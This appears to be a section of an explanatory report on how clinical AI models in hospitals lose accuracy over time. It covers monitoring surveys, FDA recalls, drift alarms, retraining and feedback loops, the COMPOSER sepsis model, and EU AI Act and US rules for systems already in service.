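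That 31% can include hospitals that monitor some of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that hospitals stated what proportion of their models they had evaluated with their own data, and researchers usually count a hospital only if the answer was most or all. A hospital that carefully monitors its sepsis alarm but ignores most of its other models would therefore count as not monitoring.

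A positive answer can be just as misleading. A hospital that tested its alarm once, in the month it was installed, could truthfully report having evaluated the model's accuracy. The monitoring figure is more relevant to ageing, but it does not show how often anyone looked at the results or whether they could have switched the model off.

The true level of monitoring may also be lower than reported. The answers usually come from a hospital's chief information officer, who may prefer not to admit to neglect. Participation is voluntary, and Huang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to respond. They gave more weight to those that did, but this cannot correct the results if hospitals that neglect monitoring also tend to ignore the survey.

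According to McDill, hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. Nong points out that poorer hospitals tend to buy "off the shelf" models, which developers may have designed for quite different patients. The hospitals that most need to check their models locally may therefore be the least able to do so.

The most recent survey ran from April to October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 69% used predictive AI. They analysed questions about which tools hospitals used, for what purpose and who had made them, but they give no new figure for local checking. The 2024 results are therefore still the latest monitoring figures described here, and they predate much of the growth in generative AI.

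### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized, and researchers have matched this list to the agency's recall records. Most of the devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require manufacturers to test a device prospectively on people.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

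*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorization. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* had reported the same 43 recalls a year earlier, using the same set of devices, so neither study independently confirms the other.

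A recall of an AI-enabled device does not necessarily mean that its AI failed. In the data Ren and colleagues analysed, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues' count includes 14 events for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical hazards.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest source on causes. The table compares 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices that had 510(k) clearance.

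| Stated cause | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 11% |
| Software changes (design change or change control) | 4% | Under 1% |

Manufacturers choose these causes from standard categories. They chose "equipment maintenance" for 590 recalls of other devices and for none of the recalls of AI devices. But there is no category for an outdated model, so a manufacturer whose model had grown inaccurate as patients changed might well report the cause as software design or "other".

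Maintenance has its own risks, although manufacturers attributed only seven of the AI device recalls to a software change or to how they had managed one.

### Weak from the start, or worn out?

Early recalls suggest that devices were already flawed when they reached the market. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 43.4% of recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared in the same way. They estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. These figures imply that, among devices not yet recalled, the rate of first recalls fell from about 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the second and third years and 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth. If ageing caused most recalls, the rate should have risen.

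Devices with less published clinical evidence were also recalled more often. Ren and colleagues report that 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. After adjusting for several other characteristics, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren and colleagues' adjusted estimate is much less certain. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

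According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, only four of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study came with details of the study's design, so even a reported study may offer limited reassurance.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch products too soon. Another possibility is that these companies' products have more users, who find and report more faults.

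The falling recall rate does not prove that devices age well, because the worst ones are recalled early. Suppose 50 of 1,000 devices are recalled within a year for a design fault, and the yearly risk of recall for the other 950 rises from 0.1% to 0.5% over five years as they age. The overall recall rate would fall from about 5% to 0.5%, even though every remaining device became riskier.

Recalls are also a poor way to detect ageing. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and a company might use such an update to quietly correct an outdated model. They had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. The data therefore suggest that weak initial validation better explains the recalls, but they do not show how many devices have become less accurate without a recall.

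An early failure can still come from a mistaken design assumption. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly associated with recalls. They suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use devices in settings that differ from the original ones. The mismatch would then exist from the first day, without any neglect.

### Errors that nobody counts

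Safety reports miss many faults, including some serious enough for a recall. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The lack of reports for another 804 devices that manufacturers had not recalled is therefore weak evidence that those devices work well.

Many hospital models are outside these databases. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI used at least some models they had developed themselves. No outside manufacturer would issue a recall for these models, so a hospital would find a decline in performance only if it looked for one. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, though a jump that large in one year may partly reflect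 who filled in the survey.

Unnoticed errors distort trends in recorded failures as well as totals. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a model that has become inaccurate. The 58 that monitor their models have a 50% chance of noticing, and the other 42 have a 10% chance, so about 33 hospitals would notice. If 80 hospitals monitored their models, about 42 would notice. Recorded failures would rise by about a quarter, although the models were no worse and patients were probably safer.

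Even a reported failure may be useless for studying the effect of software age. Ren and colleagues had to match reports to devices by manufacturer and product name. A product name does not identify the model version, and hospitals may run old and new versions at the same time, as they do with Epic's sepsis model. If a report records only that the product missed a case, readers cannot tell whether the hospital was using the current version or one it should have replaced years earlier.

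## Trials of remedies: monitoring, updating, abstaining and retiring

The surveys show how many hospitals monitor their AI models, but not whether monitoring protects patients. The best way to find out would be to apply a remedy to some systems, withhold it from others and compare the results. Researchers have rarely done this with systems in use. Most tests of remedies use stored records or simulations. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and often in radiology.

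### Alarms on inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can monitor the data entering a model, the scores it produces, or the patients' later outcomes. Outcomes show the model's errors most directly, but they arrive late. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes in acute care usually became available within hours or days, while those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks.

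*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) estimated the effect of late outcomes on monitoring a mental health model that makes 300 predictions a day. An alarm was set to go off if the model's positive predictive value (PPV) fell by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm was several days late. When they arrived a month late, it never went off, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the alarm had received outcomes for only roughly the first three. The test shows how long such an alarm can miss a drop in PPV, but it doesn't show that the alarm would never work. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that checks on outcomes suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

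Outcome data can mislead even when they arrive on time. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In a typical month of its first year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, not because the model had decayed. Among the original group, the number was still 22. An alarm based on outcomes would have gone off, but retraining the model might have been the wrong response.

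Alarms on a model's inputs are faster. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. The shift was real but did not threaten the predictions, because the model gave this test little weight.

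Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system to test alarms that do not require outcome data. They compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers, added the model's estimates for 14 possible findings, and used a statistical test to compare recent images with earlier ones. This combined alarm detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's average AUROC barely changed, so the alarm had detected a change in the patients but not a decline in the model's ability to find the 14 conditions.

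The alarm's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images. With 500, it could not detect even a large increase in the share of men. With 4,000, it detected the increase only after the researchers replaced 40% of the sample with images of men. The dataset contains about 131 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take a month. At a small hospital it could take most of a year. Sensitivity also varied with age. Replacing 5% of the sample with adults under 35 was enough to set off the alarm, but for people over 65 it took 30%.

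In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether such alarms respond to changes that matter. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring them, and ran two public models on them. One alarm monitored a model's internal representation, the numbers it calculates from an image before making a prediction, and the other monitored the predictions. The researchers also altered the internal numbers themselves in ways that cannot affect any prediction.

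| Test | Alarm on internal representation | Alarm on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 altered image conditions, two models | Went off in 97% | Went off in 52% |
| Six internal changes that left all predictions the same | Went off in all six | Went off in none |
| Unaltered images, 30 tests per model | One and two false alarms | One and two false alarms |

The alarm on the internal representation is very sensitive, but it also goes off when the predictions are unaffected, and it can miss changes in the predictions. In a further experiment with two other models, Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the predictions. The larger shifts made the risk estimates worse and set off the prediction alarm every time, but never set off the representation alarm. The shifts were artificial, and the two original models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.75.

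If 5% of tests give a false alarm, a hospital that tests 40 models once a week will have about 104 false alarms a year (40 × 52 × 0.05). Someone has to investigate each one, and after a few dozen they may stop looking carefully. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to do a proper check against outcomes. That seems better than having them trigger an automatic repair.

They also point out that an audit can give the wrong error rate if its sample no longer matches the patients. Suppose a model makes errors on 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients. The audit finds an error rate of 9.2%, but if the mix has since reversed, the true rate is 18.8%.

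Hospitals don't need a statistical alarm to detect changes they plan themselves. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team track upcoming changes in software, coding and treatment guidelines and adjust the affected models in advance. This is the remedy for the fictional laboratory's change of units. They write that hospitals have by default relied on complaints from users, by which time patients may already have been at risk. Even the specialist team described in *State of the AI*, which began developing and deploying radiology algorithms in 2019, did not begin monitoring in earnest until spring 2024.

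Watching for planned changes also has limits, because experts may misjudge which ones matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model for predicting deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, the kind of change that experts warn about, but an alarm on the model's outputs detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors began ordering fewer tests for heart failure and blood clots. The alarm detected those changes, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

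### From recalibration to retraining

Once a hospital knows that a model has become less accurate, it can update it in several ways. The mildest is recalibration, which corrects the risk estimates but keeps the order in which the model ranks patients. Suppose the sepsis alarm was built for 50 cases per 1,000 patients and the hospital now sees 20. If sepsis otherwise looks the same, the hospital can correct every estimate by multiplying its odds by a constant:

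(20/980) / (50/950) = 0.39

A patient with an estimated risk of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 0.39 gives 0.097, a risk of about 9%. The same calculation lowers a second patient's estimate from 50% to 28%. If nurses respond to any risk above 10%, the first patient no longer triggers an alert, but the second still does.

Recalibration requires little data because the hospital estimates only one or two numbers, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of patients. If the laboratory changes its units and the alarm starts to score very ill patients as healthy, adjusting every score by the same numbers won't move those patients back to the top of the list. The hospital then has to correct the input or refit the model. Refitting means estimating all the model's weights again from recent patients while keeping the same inputs and design. In a full retraining, engineers may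 also choose new inputs or a different type of model. Larger changes can fix more problems, but they require data from more recent patients and more retesting.

Hospitals are not always free to update the models they use. Davis and colleagues (2022) note that licences for commercial models may forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain them, and that suppliers may not document how they trained the models. A hospital can then measure a model's decline in performance but is not allowed to correct it. The postponed work is still technical debt, but only the supplier could do it.

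The Toronto study also tested updating. Subasri and colleagues trained their model on patients from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. They compared a locked version with versions updated on data from recent patients, so the pandemic and the hospitals were the same for every version. Testing the claim about technical debt requires comparing neglected systems with maintained ones, and this simulation comes close. Updating when a shift was detected worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not updating at all. Training for too long made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

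The paper reports an average gain in AUROC of 0.44 over the locked model, which is hard to believe. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56 on average, barely better than guessing, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives results. The 0.44 may be an error or refer to something else. The researchers also tried many combinations of settings and reported the best, which tends to make a result look better than it is. The study supports the view that updating helped during the pandemic, but it gives no usable estimate of how much.

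### When a model spoils its own training data

The feedback loop described earlier can harm patients if a hospital retrains its model on records of people whom the model has already helped.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of readings die without early treatment. The model flags all 100, and early treatment saves 20 of the 40, so the records show 20 deaths. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If doctors respond only to risks above 30%, they no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 die.

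In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. They set every model to catch 90% of cases and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag.

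A model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. If it had originally cleared 80 of every 100 survivors, it would now clear 49 to 73 and raise false alarms for the rest. Models can also spoil each other's data. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

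Vaid and colleagues concluded that no single method of updating seems to work everywhere. They advised simulating each model's updating plan at each hospital before using it, and tracking how and when predictions influence decisions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). With that record, engineers could at least separate patients whose treatment changed because of an alert from those whose treatment did not. Vaid says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that hospitals should promptly begin tracking affected patients.

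These losses are simulated, and they would be much smaller in a hospital whose staff ignore most alerts. But the mechanism is a strong objection to the idea that scheduled retraining can prevent decay, since a frozen model at least keeps what it learned from patients it had not yet influenced.

### Replacements that fail on familiar cases

An update can improve a system's average accuracy and still make it worse for people who depended on it. Suppose the old model behind a hospital alarm is right on 450 of 500 test cases and its replacement on 465. The replacement may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 25 new ones. If most of the new errors involve dialysis patients, the update will look like a failure to the dialysis nurses who had learned to trust the alarm. Staff knew the old model's mistakes and may have worked around them, but they don't yet know the new ones.

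The Toronto researchers saw a similar trade-off between hospitals. As they tuned a model on more patients from community hospitals, it consistently became less accurate at academic ones. A supplier that updates one model for all its customers could make it less accurate for some of them without noticing, because its average accuracy across all hospitals might still rise.

A hospital can usually reject such a replacement, but not when it uses a language model over the internet and the supplier retires the version it relies on. The supplier sets the date, and the hospital's prompts may work well only with the old version. The danger depends largely on earlier maintenance. If the hospital has kept a few hundred test cases with agreed answers, including the kinds of cases its staff rely on most, it can run them through the successor in a day and see what has changed. Otherwise, it has to build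 a test before the deadline or switch without one and discover the errors during patient care.

Running an open model in-house prevents a supplier from forcing its retirement. The sepsis system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) runs an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, in the University of California San Diego's own cloud environment. The team chose this arrangement partly to protect patient data. The disadvantage is that nobody will force the hospital to replace the model as its medical knowledge becomes outdated.

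### A sepsis model that can decline to answer

Designers can have a model detect unfamiliar patients and give no prediction for them, instead of updating it to handle them. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built such a model, COMPOSER, and described it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021).

COMPOSER first condenses a patient's measurements into a shorter list of numbers. It then uses a method called conformal prediction to measure how unusual these numbers are compared with two stored sets of earlier patients, one with sepsis and one without. In a simplified example, if the designers set the limit at 95% and 99% of the patients in a set are more typical than the new patient, the new patient does not fit that set. COMPOSER labels a patient who fits neither set "indeterminate". For everyone else, a neural network calculates the risk of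 sepsis.

The researchers tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients in two US health systems. In emergency departments, it declined to make 14% to 16% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% for those with it. In intensive care, it declined 25% to 28% and 12% to 14%, respectively. COMPOSER makes a new prediction every hour, so a patient who gets no score at noon may get one an hour later. In the median test group, only 1.1% of sepsis patients had all their relevant predictions declined.

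In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures covered the same alarms, correct alarms would also have fallen by about 84%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers having set both models to the same sensitivity. They presumably counted alarms differently for the two measures, so the 85% may overstate the relief for staff.

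Staff still have to look after the patients COMPOSER declines. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. If the screen shows no alert for either, a nurse may assume that an indeterminate patient does not have sepsis. But asking nurses to check every declined case would be inefficient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and COMPOSER declines 8% of the sepsis cases and 15% of the others. It would decline 4 patients with sepsis and about 143 without. Only one in 37 of the declined patients would have sepsis, compared with one in 20 overall. The researchers suggested sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, and ordering further tests for some of them.

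They also suggest using the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases as a trigger for reviewing the model. This check would be easy to run because it doesn't require outcome data. But a sudden change, such as new laboratory equipment, could raise the share from 15% to 60% overnight. Staff would then have to manage without the model for most patients, possibly at their busiest time. Abstaining also can't help with concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

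### Did COMPOSER save lives?

The San Diego team later measured patient outcomes, which few studies in this field have done. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared the 705 days before COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments with the 145 days after. Of the 1,152 sepsis patients in the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model that adjusted for age, illness, season and other factors. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 lives. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

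This is encouraging, but the study was not a randomized trial and had no comparison group from the same months. The death rate among sepsis patients was 10.3% before COMPOSER and fell by 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from a prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths.

Because the study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and antibiotics, the alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. Recorded sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, or roughly 110 extra patients over the period. If all the extra patients were mild cases and survived, the death rate among the rest would be about 10.5%, close to the old rate. That assumption is extreme, and the similar severity of illness at the onset of sepsis in the two periods counts against it.

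The study evaluated the whole programme, including staff training and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's alerts before nurses saw them, so its results don't show how much the model's ability to abstain contributed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, argues that the benefit of such models depends both on their predictions and on how staff receive and act on alerts. COMPOSER was also new, so the five months of data provide little evidence about ageing. To prepare for ageing, the team built a dashboard that compares the median of every input with its normal range, checked sensitivity and PPV every two weeks, and wrote down in advance how far performance could fall before they would retrain the model. By the time of publication, it had not fallen that far.

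### Restricting use and switching off

Restricting where a system operates can reduce risk at once, without a new model. California's freeway restrictions on Waymo are one example. Vanderbilt's hospital could likewise limit its suicide model to the original group of patients, and staff would again need to screen about 22 people per case instead of 136. Patients outside that group would lose whatever benefit the model gave them. Davis and colleagues think screening even 136 people per case may be worthwhile for some clinics, which is a judgement about the cost of screening rather than about the model.

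A restriction can also move a risk elsewhere. A passenger who cannot take a driverless taxi on the freeway may travel on city streets, where there are more pedestrians, or drive themselves while tired.

Switching a system off is the most drastic remedy, and sometimes the right one, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. Whether it helps depends on how well people do without the system. Suppose 10 patients a day develop sepsis. Before a hospital had an alarm, staff recognized 6 of them in time, and with the alarm they recognized 8. After years of neglect, the alarm has become so unreliable that staff who follow it now recognize only 5. If they could still find 6 on their own, the hospital should turn it off. But if they are out of practice and would find only 4, they would miss one more patient a day if the hospital turned it off immediately, so it would first have to rebuild the old routine.

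A hospital rarely knows that last number, because it has no patients without the alarm. It could find out by turning the alarm off for short, planned periods with extra staff on duty. These shutdowns would also reveal any undeclared consumers of the scores. In 2022, Davis and colleagues called for guidance on how to tell staff about a paused model and what information they need during the pause.

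### A known old model or an untested new one

Many operators eventually have to choose between a system whose faults they know and a replacement with better reported performance. Organizations still running Epic's original sepsis model face this choice. Familiarity with the old model is an advantage, but a hospital has it only if it has measured the model's performance recently, since a validation from 2018 describes how the model worked on that year's patients.

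The San Diego team's switch from COMPOSER to its successor is a good example of how to compare two versions. Shashikumar and colleagues tested both on the same patients, first on stored records and then on new patients in May and June 2024. The old version sent an alert for any score of 0.6 or more. The new one does so automatically only above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model reads the patient's notes, and the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

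| Patients | Version | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,746 from stored records, 290 with sepsis | Old | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| | New | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 754 new patients, 139 with sepsis | Old | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| | New | 70.8% | 58.2% |

The second comparison is more convincing, because the team had used the stored records to develop the new version. More than half of the new version's alerts were correct, up from a quarter, with no loss of sensitivity. But the two versions may have caught different patients, even with equal sensitivity. A score between 0.6 and 0.75 used to trigger an alert and now may not, for instance if the doctor has not yet written the notes. Before switching, a hospital should list the sepsis patients whom only the old version caught and ask a doctor whether those patients have something in common.

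How long to test a replacement depends on how bad the old model is. Suppose a hospital runs a new alarm silently and it misses 15 of the first 60 sepsis cases, or 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 37%. If the old alarm misses 45%, even a 37% miss rate would be an improvement, and further delay would do more harm than good. If the old alarm misses 30%, the hospital should keep testing, because the new one could be worse.

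The test should also include conditions that are likely to come next, such as a new laboratory analyser or winter flu patients, because two models with equal scores today can perform differently under them. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* advises keeping a locked copy of each version with a record of the data and software behind it, and reassessing its performance after any retraining, new threshold or changed input. A hospital with such a copy can go back to the old model if the new one performs poorly, provided the old model still works with the hospital's current data.

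## Legal texts: what is required of systems already in service

Testing and updating an old system cost money, and suppliers and hospitals may not spend it unless the law makes them. For a system already in use, a legal duty usually begins when a deadline passes, someone changes the system, someone discovers a defect, or a regulator sets a condition in an operating permit. A change in the patients or the roads does not by itself trigger most of these duties, so a system can become less accurate for years without anyone breaking the law.

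### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which checks areas including risk management, documentation and accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs independent safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the rules on medical devices.

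In December 2026 none of these requirements applied yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

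Article 111 covers high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements start. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 alarm indefinitely without the alarm meeting the high-risk requirements.

The exemption also covers new units. Under the amending regulation, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could buy the 2027 alarm in 2035, when its patients might differ greatly from those in the training data.

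Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline, 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has changed the design. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether every publicly funded hospital counts as one.

The Act has little direct effect on cars, because vehicle safety laws are in a part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The EU plans to write matching requirements into the vehicle laws.

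### What counts as a significant change

According to *Recital 177* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. Schnurr (2026) explains the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE written with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Under *Article 43* in the same edition, the system then needs a new assessment, even if its current user continues to use it.

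Ordinary maintenance can come close to this line. The Commission's text of *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require reassessment, yet a hospital may need one because the old system no longer gets security fixes. Schnurr points to general EU product guidance, under which software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The guidance also lets a supplier skip repeat tests on anything a modification does not affect.

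Retraining is harder to classify. Schnurr describes a company that regularly retrains a recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the model's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The same could happen with a retrained sepsis alarm. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

The definition compares a change with what the supplier planned in the initial assessment, but a system sold before the requirements applied never had an assessment under the Act. It is unclear whether a plan approved under medical device law would count instead.

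### US medical devices

A regulation quoted by the FDA requires manufacturers of devices with 510(k) clearance to submit a new notification before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Other FDA guidance explains that devices that went through the stricter premarket approval process need a supplementary application for device changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A change only in the patients a device is used on does not trigger either requirement.

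A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends including a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might propose to retrain it every year on data from recent patients, using the same inputs. The maker would release a new version only if it caught at least 80% of cases overall and at least 75% in every age group, and wrongly flagged at most 10% of patients without sepsis.

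Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new application to release a version that passes these tests. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Before adding a new blood test to the inputs or offering the alarm for children, the manufacturer would have to check whether the ordinary rules required one.

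For devices already in use, the FDA mainly requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. An alarm that no longer meets its stated sensitivity could count as malfunctioning, but someone would first have to measure its sensitivity.

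FDA regulations do not generally require manufacturers to regularly measure an AI device's accuracy in hospitals. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that they plan such monitoring, but its guidance is not binding. Monitoring can become compulsory for a particular device, for instance if the FDA makes it a condition of approval or the manufacturer includes it in an authorized change control plan.

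### US vehicles

Vehicle manufacturers in the United States certify their own products and generally do not need federal approval for a software update. Their main duty towards cars already on the road begins when they learn of a defect and decide in good faith that it affects safety. They then have five working days to report it to NHTSA, and must notify owners and provide a remedy. The remedy is free unless the car was first sold more than 15 years earlier. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, even if the manufacturer denies that there is a defect.

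It is less clear whether a system is defective if it works as it did when new but the roads have changed. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. The court included failures caused by foreseeable poor maintenance but excluded those caused by normal deterioration from age and wear. A clouded camera lens might fall under that exclusion. A model that misreads a new kind of lane marking has not worn out, because its code has not changed since the car was sold. NHTSA could argue that the manufacturer should have expected road markings to change, and the manufacturer could reply that the car met every reasonable standard when it was sold.

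A permit avoids this argument because it regulates where and how a company operates its cars. A state that licenses driverless services can restrict them when conditions become too difficult for the software, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. It can then require the company to show that its cars are safe before it lifts the restriction. In effect, the state narrows the operational design domain by law. This works only where the law requires an operating permit, and a private owner of a car with driver assistance needs a driving licence but no permit for the software.

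### One hospital model, untouched for eight years

Suppose a supplier sells a sepsis alarm to a hospital in August 2026, and nobody changes it for eight years. The hospital sees 500 sepsis cases a year. As its patients grow older and their treatment changes, the alarm's sensitivity falls steadily from 80% to 60%. The average loss is 10 percentage points, so the alarm misses 500 × 8 × 0.10 = 400 more cases than if it had stayed at 80%.

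The table applies each kind of trigger to this alarm, assuming it counts as a high-risk system in the EU and has 510(k) clearance in the United States.

| Trigger | Rule | Effect on the untouched alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Date | EU deadline for systems intended for public authorities | Supplier and hospital must comply by August 2030, if the deadline covers them |
| Change to the system | Article 111 for other systems, and FDA rules on modified devices | None, because only the patients and their treatment changed |
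| Discovered defect | FDA reporting rules, and recall duties like those for vehicles | None until someone notices the decline or links an injury to the alarm |
| Permit condition | A hospital version of the permits for driverless taxis (hypothetical) | A regulator could demand yearly test results or limit the alarm to certain patients |

The 2030 deadline would fall halfway through the eight years, when the alarm would have missed 100 extra cases (500 × 4 × 0.05). If compliance restored its sensitivity to 80% and the same decline began again, it would miss another 100 by 2034, for a total of 200 extra missed cases instead of 400. An assessment might not restore the full 80%, but it would give the supplier a reason to measure the alarm's performance.

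The exemption in Article 111 applies only to the AI Act. EU medical device law still requires manufacturers to collect and review information about their devices in use and to correct problems they find. That review could reveal the decline earlier if hospitals send the manufacturer data on missed cases as well as complaints about false alarms.

### Do change-based rules reward neglect?

If a system needs a new assessment only after a change, leaving it unchanged is the cheapest way to comply. Suppose retraining the alarm would cost its supplier €50,000 and bring in €200,000 through renewed contracts. The supplier would gain €150,000, so it would retrain the alarm. If retraining also required a €300,000 reassessment, the supplier would lose €150,000 and would leave the alarm as it is, even though the retrained version would be better for patients.

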